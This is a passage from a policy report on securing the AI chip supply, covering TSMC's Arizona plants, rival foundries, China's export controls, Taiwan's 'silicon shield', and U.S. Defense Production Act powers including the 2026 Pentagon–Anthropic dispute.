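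The market value of old chips doesn't always fall. *GPU depreciation* cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Digital Citizen's *Nvidia A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise as AI demand stays strong* describes a similar rise for older and newer models, though The Information has since reported falling rents. But high rents are a reason to use a chip rather than store it. At $2.35 an hour, the owner of an idle H100 forgoes about $20,000 a year. A developer would usually do better to run all its chips and plan which work to stop in a crisis. Helium, chemicals and spare parts for machines that are staying in service are better to store, because progress in chip design does not make them obsolete.

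Spare capacity matters most where no other manufacturer can step in, as with TSMC's packaging lines. Toyota, by contrast, found substitutes when a fire stopped production of a brake valve in 1997. It recruited 36 other manufacturers, including one that had only made sewing machines, and its Japanese factories were running again within five days.

To secure spare capacity, many American electricity markets pay power companies years ahead to have plants available at times of peak demand. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* identifies recurring problems with regulators buying more capacity than they need and with some plants failing to deliver when called on. A regulator buying spare chip-making capacity would have a harder task, because it would have to guess which manufacturing process and which memory AI developers would want years later. A second supplier that sells chips every day avoids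 much of this problem because it has to keep up with what its customers want.

### The chip buyers who stayed in Taiwan

American officials gave chip buyers unusually direct warnings. In the fall of 2021, Mickle reports, the White House held a classified briefing for chip executives on the danger of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. The executives were skeptical, because the press had already reported much of the information and an attack would hurt China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told them that governments seize territory even at great economic cost. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open", but the companies placed no significant new orders for American chips.

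The break-even rule can explain this without assuming that anyone was foolish. The American chips cost over 25% more and were also a generation behind, so the true premium was higher than in the example. An executive who put the chance of a cutoff at 5% a year could believe the briefing and still decide to stay.

Competition seems to have mattered too. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey made the argument about failing together when he said executives reason that "if we're screwed, everyone else is screwed", and so do nothing. The account contains no evidence that buyers were counting on a rescue. There is also little sign that companies overpaid to profit from a shortage. Elon Musk came closest when he arranged for Samsung to make Tesla's chips in Texas. People familiar with the deal attributed it to his concern about an attack on Taiwan.

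No single buyer could create a second source of chips, which is another obstacle the theories largely overlook. Chipmakers would not finish American factories without orders, and buyers would not order chips that nobody could yet make well. Intel and Samsung failed to find the customers that their federal grants required, so the government cut the grants by a combined $2.3 billion. Buyers could not get TSMC's newest process in Arizona at any price, because Taiwan unofficially requires the company to use it on the island first.

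Tariff threats got chip buyers to act faster than warnings or grants had. Early in 2025, President Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that he planned tariffs on chips. Within weeks, Nvidia agreed to buy more chips made in Arizona, and TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told chip executives to buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff.

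For the company in the example, such a tariff would cost up to $10 billion a year, compared with $1.25 billion for moving half its orders. Moving would be cheaper on average if the company saw more than a one-in-eight chance that the tariff would take effect. A tariff also falls only on companies that stay, which puts them at a disadvantage to rivals that move. The quick response therefore supports the explanation based on competition, though a tariff was also more likely than a war. Much of the account comes from unnamed people, some of them officials with an interest in blaming the industry, and TSMC and Nvidia declined to comment.

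### Who ends up paying

Grants put the cost of a second source on taxpayers, while tariffs put it on chip buyers and, through higher prices, on their customers. An advantage of tariffs is that chip users pay for the protection. But tariffs raise the cost of American data centers compared with those abroad, and a company that doubts the tariff will last may promise factories and then delay building them.

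Under a price floor, the government would compensate chipmakers when prices fall below a set level, which would cost taxpayers little in a boom and a lot in a recession. The payments could keep open backup factories that chipmakers might otherwise close in a downturn, so that they are available in a later war. The government would not have to decide how many chips the country needs, but it couldn't be sure how many it would get.

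China has an easier decision. American export controls have already cut it off from the best foreign-made AI chips, so the chance of a cutoff in the break-even rule is 100%, and even very expensive factories at home can be worth building. Taiwan would bear more of the damage than anyone, but a second foundry abroad would do little to help it during a blockade. Stored fuel, which keeps its value, would protect it more.

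Countries that only buy chips are the most tempted to let others pay for resilience. They benefit when a new factory in Arizona adds to the world's supply, and a small country could never justify building its own. But the United States might keep Arizona's chips for itself in a crisis, as China did with its helium.

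## How far have countries and firms spread their chip supply?

A new factory protects chip buyers only against failures it does not share with the old one. TSMC's plants in Arizona could keep making processors during a blockade of Taiwan, but they still depend on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, ASML's machines and, for now, Taiwanese packaging. A true second source would be a different company that could deliver finished accelerators when TSMC could not. By December 2026, only China had anything close to that, and its chips were well behind the leading ones.

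### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC broke ground on its fifth chip plant in Phoenix on December 4, 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The dates in the table also come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *TSMC Earnings Call* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October investor call.

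| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometer | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometer | Installing machines; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometer and A16, its successor | Machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | – | Under construction, with no public production date |
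| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

TSMC's first Arizona plant has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, so American buyers are not paying for a large share of defective chips.

But Arizona remains years behind Taiwan in technology. TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before Arizona is due to start, and the gap for 2-nanometer chips will probably be about four years. Nvidia's B300 uses a version of the 4-nanometer process, so the first plant can make its processors. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators use 3-nanometer chips, which Arizona cannot make until the second plant opens.

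In a crisis, even the first plant could make a large number of AI processors by taking capacity from phones. It is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If a wafer yields 500 phone-sized chips (an assumption), Apple's order takes 200,000 wafers a year. At 48 good AI processors per wafer, and two in each B300, the same wafers could supply 4.8 million accelerators, but the United States would need somewhere to package them.

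TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In January the company was still applying for a permit for its first packaging plant in Arizona, Focus Taiwan reported. Two such plants should open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, also aims to start production in Arizona in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is turning a town in southern Taiwan into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026).

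TSMC has no firm schedule for spending the planned $265 billion, and Wei said the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The money would pay for 12 plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. If it spent 30% of that in Arizona each year, the full amount would take about 14 years to spend, or about 12 if the annual budget rose to the $75 billion that analysts expect for 2027.

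### Two different versions of 40%

The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick separately proposed moving 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States. In February 2026, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, responded to Lutnick's proposal by saying that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity there was "impossible".

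Customers in North America account for about three-quarters of TSMC's sales. If they also buy three-quarters of its advanced chips, TSMC could meet 40% of their demand from Arizona with 30% of its advanced capacity there, and 53% with 40% there.

The smaller shift is close to what TSMC already plans. In April 2025, when it had promised $165 billion, Wei said Arizona would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. Meeting the deadline would be hard, because TSMC may have only two Arizona plants in volume production by January 2029, and it expects to more than double its 2-nanometer output in 2027, all of it in Taiwan. Over the next several years it plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

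Trump has predicted that the United States will have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that the new plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the AI race with China reaches a decisive stage, citing shortages of labor and water. Intel's and Samsung's American plants could help meet the 40% target, but a processor made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan might also count toward it.

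### What the American plants cost, and who pays

The premium for American-made chips may be smaller than executives told Mickle. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost AMD more than 5% but less than 20% more than Taiwanese ones. If the premium is 10% instead of 25%, the company in the earlier example breaks even at a 3.3% yearly chance of a cutoff instead of 8.3%. Many more buyers might then pay the premium voluntarily.

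TSMC bears some of the cost. It expects its overseas plants to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points later. On 2026 sales of about $176 billion, 2 points is $3.5 billion and 4 points is $7 billion. TSMC can afford this with a 66% gross margin, though profit at its Arizona business has been erratic. That profit fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce. By July 2026 the first plant was contributing to profits, Chen reports.

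Building in America also takes longer. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The second Arizona plant will have taken nearly five years from announcement to production.

The US government subsidizes chip plants mainly through a tax credit. A 2025 law raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the investment in a plant, provided construction began by the end of 2026. For a $20 billion plant, the credit is worth up to $7 billion, more than the $6.6 billion grant TSMC won for its first three Arizona plants. The deadline may partly explain why TSMC broke ground in December.

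The tariffs have so far been milder than Lutnick's 100% threat. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centers. In a trade deal the same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit to support them. The deal also lets a company with new American chip plants import 1.5 times those plants' output without paying these tariffs. A company that makes 100 wafers in America can therefore import 150 more, in which case 40% of its American supply is made there. While the plants are under construction, the allowance is 2.5 times their planned capacity, so companies benefit from starting to build even if they finish late.

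### Can Intel or Samsung become a second source?

Intel began volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own processors. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. The Lowy Institute saw the plan as evidence that Washington did not want to rely on TSMC alone. The stake makes it harder for Intel to abandon manufacturing but does not bring it customers. Samsung's new plant in Texas has a large customer in Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips.

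Wei told analysts that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new technology, try it on test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Intel's long search for foundry customers suggests he is largely right.

Packaging might be easier to duplicate. Wei said he would welcome more use of EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging method, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. If Intel can run the method reliably at high volume, a processor made in Arizona could be packaged into a finished accelerator without going to Taiwan, although most of the memory would still come from South Korea. Intel may not be able to package the largest accelerators yet. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography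 machine can print at once, and that he thought no other company could do this.

TSMC is also trying to keep Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant and a possible rival, in its own network. It is discussing using capacity there but insists on operating any plant it uses. Such a deal could add a lot of capacity in America without adding a second company that knows how to run it.

### China's home-made chips

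China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain itself, according to Goujon and colleagues. For now, its developers fill gaps by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the output of American ones. New American rules could restrict all three.

Self-reliance can make chip production slower and more wasteful. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. Every extra exposure takes time and can ruin some chips. In a hypothetical process with 50 extra exposures that each ruin 1% of the chips, about 40% would be lost.

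China's finished chips are also weaker. Huawei rated the Ascend 950, scheduled for 2026, at 1 petaflop (a million billion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 4.5, so a developer needs four or five of Huawei's chips to replace one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 would together have about 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia made. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, aimed to start mass-producing a type of memory in 2026 that SK Hynix had introduced four years earlier.

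Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for advanced chips, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, citing the Financial Times. Export controls already keep Chinese designers' best AI chips out of those foundries but still allow some phone chips. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, for example, uses a 3-nanometer process that no Chinese foundry can match. If the ban also covered phone makers, their new chips could be slower or use more power.

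A ban would give SMIC the guaranteed customers that Intel lacks, and their orders could pay for new production lines. But it could reduce the supply of AI chips at first, because more companies would compete for the same scarce capacity. Self-reliance also protects China much better from export controls than from a war, because SMIC makes its most advanced chips mainly in Shanghai, where missiles or a loss of power could stop production.

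### What Japan, South Korea and Europe add

Japan is the most promising site for a second source outside the United States. TSMC's first plant there makes older chips, including image sensors for cameras, but its second is due to make 3-nanometer chips in 2028. Rapidus, a state-backed company that licensed technology from IBM, would be independent of TSMC but has never mass-produced a chip. It made its first 2-nanometer transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Japan's government has planned about 2.9 trillion yen (nearly $20 billion) of support.

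South Korea's Samsung is the only company that makes advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages. It could in principle build an entire accelerator if a customer redesigned its chip for Samsung's process. But relying on South Korea for processors too would concentrate risk, because the country already makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan, which makes it a weaker backup. It expects a new plant in Idaho to begin production in 2027.

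Europe has a near-monopoly on the best lithography machines but makes no leading-edge processors for outside customers. TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany, will make chips for cars and industrial equipment. Intel cancelled a €30 billion project in Magdeburg in 2025. The European Union aims for 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but its auditors expect about 12%.

| Program | A company other than TSMC? | What it could provide if Taiwan were cut off | What could still stop it |
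|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | No | Processors now, finished accelerators from about 2028 | Lack of packaging, memory or help from Taiwan |
| TSMC in Japan | No | 3-nanometer processors from 2028 | Lack of packaging; a war that spread to Japan |
| Intel | Yes | Processors and packaging, after customers redesign their chips | Too few customers |
| Samsung | Yes | Complete accelerators, after a redesign | A war or blockade affecting South Korea |
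| Rapidus | Yes | 2-nanometer processors, if its process works | Poor yield |
| SMIC and Huawei | Yes | Accelerators for China | Aging foreign tools; attacks on the mainland |
| TSMC in Dresden | No | Car and industrial chips | Little relevance to AI |

All the programs except China's rely on new machines from ASML, and even SMIC uses ASML's older ones. Spreading out the factories makes ASML relatively more important, because a fire or sabotage at its Dutch plant would still delay expansion everywhere.

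### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that intends to make the AI supply chain more secure. By April 2026 it had 14 signatories:

- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Europe: Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- The Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- The United States

Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the group's principles in a joint statement with Washington in January.

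Members promise to cooperate on investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on suppliers that could coerce them. The declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it gives no member a right to another's chips. By contrast, oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and the agency can coordinate their release. Choosing friendly suppliers also has limits. Qatar, a member, was still willing to sell helium in 2026, but a war stopped production.

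The group could still help if members used it to guarantee orders for each other's factories. Goujon and colleagues argue that no single Western market is large enough to match China's scale, so allies need to pool their demand. They also want allies to act together to deter China from cutting off critical materials. Without shared purchases or a shared response, each member would have a strong incentive to make its own deal with Beijing.

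### Two shortages in 2025

China showed in 2025 how quickly it could use that leverage. On April 4, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Chip tools and hard drives use such magnets, but carmakers ran short first. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

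Exports recovered over the summer after American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June and China approved more licenses. In October China announced much broader rules, including case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met on October 30, China suspended those rules for a year but kept the April licensing system.

Diplomacy ended the shortage after a few months, before new mines or factories could. In July the US Defense Department had agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and to guarantee it a ten-year minimum price that was nearly double the market price. The company planned to make 10,000 tons of magnets a year, compared with the roughly 58,000 tons China exported in 2024. Japan began diversifying after a similar dispute in 2010 and still gets more than half its rare earths from China.

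On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move technology and production to China. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but finishes about 70% of its chips in China, so the ban stopped shipments of chips whose wafers were made in Hamburg. The chips are simple and often cost a few cents, but without them Honda had to halt production in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America.

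Nexperia's deliveries from Dongguan began to resume in early November, about five weeks after the ban, when China allowed exemptions following the Trump-Xi meeting. The Netherlands suspended its order on November 19. Supply did not fully recover, because Nexperia's Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese side. Chips made in Arizona have the same weakness as long as they need packaging in Taiwan.

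China's restrictions also reach Taiwan. China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. A new chip plant in Arizona or Japan might also need Chinese germanium, so moving the factory would not remove the risk of losing supply.

### Did Taiwan's chips ever deter Beijing?

The silicon shield could protect Taiwan in two ways. China might avoid a war because it needs Taiwan's chips, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

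It is unclear from history whether either effect is real. China did not invade Taiwan in the four decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and it has not invaded since. It fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. It did so again in 2022, when TSMC already made most of the world's advanced chips, so chips have clearly not prevented threats. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, long before it depended on TSMC for AI. Both countries also had strong reasons other than chips to care about Taiwan.

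The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing's claim to Taiwan does not depend on economics. China is planning an AI industry that does without TSMC's factories, which would make little sense if Xi wanted to capture them. This plan is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to get chips. But it also gives China less reason to avoid a war, because China loses less if its companies already use SMIC.

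Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that a war could hurt America's AI industry more than China's. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, they might therefore attack partly to stop it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most, and they list reasons for caution, including a weak economy and doubts about whether China's army is ready. Beijing may also think American predictions about AI are exaggerated.

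Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the whole production network deters conflict. An army that captures an oil field gets the oil, but captured chip factories would soon stop without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. They find that trade still deters conflict when production is globalized, but that the effect depends on what countries trade, especially whether the goods have substitutes.

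That is a convincing argument against invading to run the factories, but a weaker one against invading for political reasons or to deny Taiwan's chips to others. Pham and Scholten also cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. American controls have given Chinese leaders good reason to expect less access to advanced chips and tools. But China would also lose a great deal of other trade in a war, which may deter its leaders more than the loss of AI chips.

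### Would factories abroad make Taiwan less safe?

Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will have less reason to defend them once it can make its own chips. The Stimson Center says Washington's forceful approach has reduced their trust in the United States, but argues that closer business ties could strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield" by giving Americans a larger stake in the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, agrees that these ties could draw the United States closer to Taiwan, but sees this as a danger. He argues that protecting TSMC's factories there could not justify a war with a nuclear-armed China.

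The shield can also expose Taiwan to pressure from its friends. The Lowy Institute warns that Washington could use the island's dependence on chip exports to extract costly concessions. It suggests an "AI shield", in which Taiwan would work with more countries and also become important for AI research, infrastructure and governance. That might help Taiwan's diplomacy, but other countries could replace its software or policy advice much more easily than they could replace TSMC.

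Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that China will gain less by cutting off Taiwan once plants abroad can meet more of America's needs. If China's leaders wanted to slow American AI, they would therefore have a reason to act before those plants were ready. In 2025 the pair thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. New factories could therefore make a war slightly more attractive in the late 2020s and less attractive in the 2030s.

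TSMC's building plans suggest that both effects will be gradual. The company plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and about six abroad. If Taiwan now has 95% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, and the new plants are all the same size and together double the total, Taiwan's share would fall only to about 82%. Taiwan's unofficial rule that TSMC must use its newest process at home first would also keep the most advanced chips there. Keeping production in Taiwan preserves whatever protection the shield provides, but leaves American AI developers more exposed if it fails.

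## What could governments do with chips and money once a crisis begins?

Chip plants under construction in Arizona and Japan could not help AI developers in the first months of a blockade, so governments would have to work with the chips already installed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government is the only one that could influence most of the world's AI compute by dealing with just these companies.

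### How much compute could a leading developer gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google and Meta use many of their own for things other than frontier AI. The table gives rough estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

| User | H100-equivalents | Share |
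|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.65 million | 4% |
| Frontier labs at Google and Meta | 2.4 million | 15% |
| Everything else | 10.25 million | 64% |

"Everything else" includes the recommender systems that choose ads and posts, cloud customers' own models, smaller AI developers, image and video generation, and research in biology and robotics.

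If a government halved those other uses and gave all the freed chips to OpenAI, the company would have 6.8 million H100-equivalents. That is four times as many as before, an increase equal to about a year of growth at its 2024 and 2025 pace. If the five developers shared the freed chips equally, OpenAI would have 2.7 million, an increase equal to about four months of growth at that pace.

The American government could not reach every chip. If 72% of the stock is in the United States and the five developers' chips are all there, other American users have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Halving their use would raise OpenAI's total to at most 4.6 million, or 2.7 times its starting level. Some of those chips would be old, and Google's chips need different software. Many are in scattered buildings that can serve users but are poorly suited to training one large model. OpenAI would probably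 do best to serve its users from the scattered chips and train at the large sites.

Reallocating chips by halving recommender systems would also leave Google and Meta with less money for new chips when deliveries resumed, because those systems bring in much of the advertising income that pays for the companies' data centers.

The potential gain is also likely to shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five, which would leave little to take from anyone else.

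Markets already move chips between developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In a shortage, a government would mainly need to intervene for users such as hospitals, universities and safety testers, who could not outbid OpenAI, or for urgent military work.

### Priority orders and allocation

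The main American tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two DPA powers that people often confuse.

A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's ordinary customers. If the Pentagon placed one with Amazon for 500,000 H100-equivalents of cloud computing, Amazon would have to fill it first and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The law protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. The government still pays, and a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not sell. Officials use this power routinely, including for software and computing services.

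Allocation lets the government decide how much of a scarce product each user gets. Under Commerce Department rules, the government can make a company reserve capacity, order it to do or stop doing something, or cap the amount that goes to a particular use. For example, officials could tell Google to reserve a fifth of its chips for defense orders, or limit the compute that Meta uses for recommendations.

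According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify during a blockade of Taiwan, but probably not in a recession, when they would be easier to get. A president would also have to explain why a private company's next model served national defense, which is easier for a military system than for a consumer chatbot.

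The US government has barely used allocation since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits and few officials have practiced it. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. The hyperscalers know which jobs run on which chips, so the government would need their help to avoid switching off something important.

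A voluntary agreement might therefore work faster. Another part of the DPA lets competitors coordinate, under official supervision, in ways that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. The five hyperscalers could use it to pool spare chips and agree on which services to cut first.

The DPA's main powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. A stopgap budget law moved the date from September 30, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) show. The DPA's provisions for voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits do not expire. The main powers lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not restore them until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If a war began during a lapse, Congress would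 probably act quickly, but orders issued in the first days could be challenged.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but let presidents use the priority and allocation powers only after declaring an emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days, and a long chip shortage could outlast that limit.

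### Price caps, seizure and export limits

The original DPA also let the government requisition property and set prices. Congress allowed both powers to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president would now need a joint resolution of Congress to cap chip rents under the DPA.

A price cap would work best if the government also decided who gets the chips. Suppose a shortage pushed the rent for an H100 to $10 an hour and the government capped it at $3. More users would want chips than could have them, so owners would choose among them by some rule other than price, such as favoring existing customers.

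Seizing a data center is legally harder and would gain the government little. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. A different law lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory military order, but the government must pay compensation. The government would also need the same engineers to keep the data center running.

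Governments can impose export limits much faster, but these only stop new shipments. Chips already in Malaysia or Norway stay there. The table compares the main powers.

| Power | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | DPA, in routine use | Mobilization law | Chips Act, for certain factories |
| Allocation | DPA, rarely used | Mobilization law | Mostly national laws |
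| Price caps | Need a vote in Congress | Price law | National laws |
| Seizure | Narrow powers, with compensation | Mobilization law, with compensation | National laws, with compensation |
| Export limits | Licenses | Licenses | Temporary EU-wide licenses |

China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to requisition civilian property and take special control of finance, energy, telecommunications and trade once it orders a mobilization. The government may not need the law, because companies usually follow informal instructions. In 2025, for example, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

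Europe's crisis powers are designed for its own chip industry, which makes few products for AI. Once EU governments declare a chip crisis under the 2023 Chips Act, the European Commission can send priority orders to factories that received special status or agreed to accept such orders in return for public aid. That might help carmakers, but it gives the Commission no control over an American company's AI servers. In the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch government relied instead on a national law from 1952.

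### What happened to Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how far an American administration might go against an AI developer, although it was about how the armed forces could use a model, not who should have chips.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits. On February 24, Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to drop them (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026) and said he might otherwise use the Defense Production Act.

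Rozenshtein thought the legal case could go either way. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and the allocation power lets a president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that a model without its usage rules was a product it did not sell. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend, because it would have looked more like a demand for a new product and raised free speech questions.

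By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare. Hegseth instead moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition during which it would keep serving the military. He made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over them:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company.
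- In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).
- In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The government found it easier to stop buying from Anthropic than to force it to sell. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, so a penalty can put heavy pressure on a developer even if a compulsory order might fail in court. In a war, judges would probably defer more to the president.

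The episode could also have damaged the DPA. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The unanimous House committee vote came seven weeks later, so at least some of that support survived.

A government that wanted Anthropic's computing power rather than its models would have more success approaching Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips Anthropic rents.

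### Loans, guarantees, purchases and shares

Government money would help more in a recession than in a war. If a blockade stopped chip deliveries, loans to AI developers would mostly push up the rent for existing chips. If lenders panicked while chip factories were still running, the same loans could keep chip orders and construction going.

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. The data center company described earlier owes $10 billion, earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs and would default if it had to refinance at 14%. With a guarantee, lenders might charge 5% and the government a 2% fee, so the company would pay $700 million a year and survive. If it still had a 20% chance of failing, and creditors would recover 40% of the debt in that case, the government's expected loss would be $1.2 billion, or six years of fees.

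A purchase commitment guarantees demand instead. Suppose the government promised to rent 500,000 H100-equivalents at $9,000 a year each if their owners couldn't find a better customer. It would pay nothing in a boom and $4.5 billion a year in a slump, when it could let scientists or safety testers use the chips. During the Korean War, the US government promised to buy aluminum that new smelters could not sell, which helped roughly double American capacity.

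An equity stake lets taxpayers share in any recovery. The United States committed $182 billion to rescue the insurer AIG, starting in 2008, and made a profit of about $23 billion. It put about $80 billion into the car industry and lost more than $9 billion. A government that owns part of an AI developer might also hesitate to delay a dangerous model, since the delay would lower the value of its shares. In June 2026, a Senate panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's stakes in companies and creating an oversight board (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

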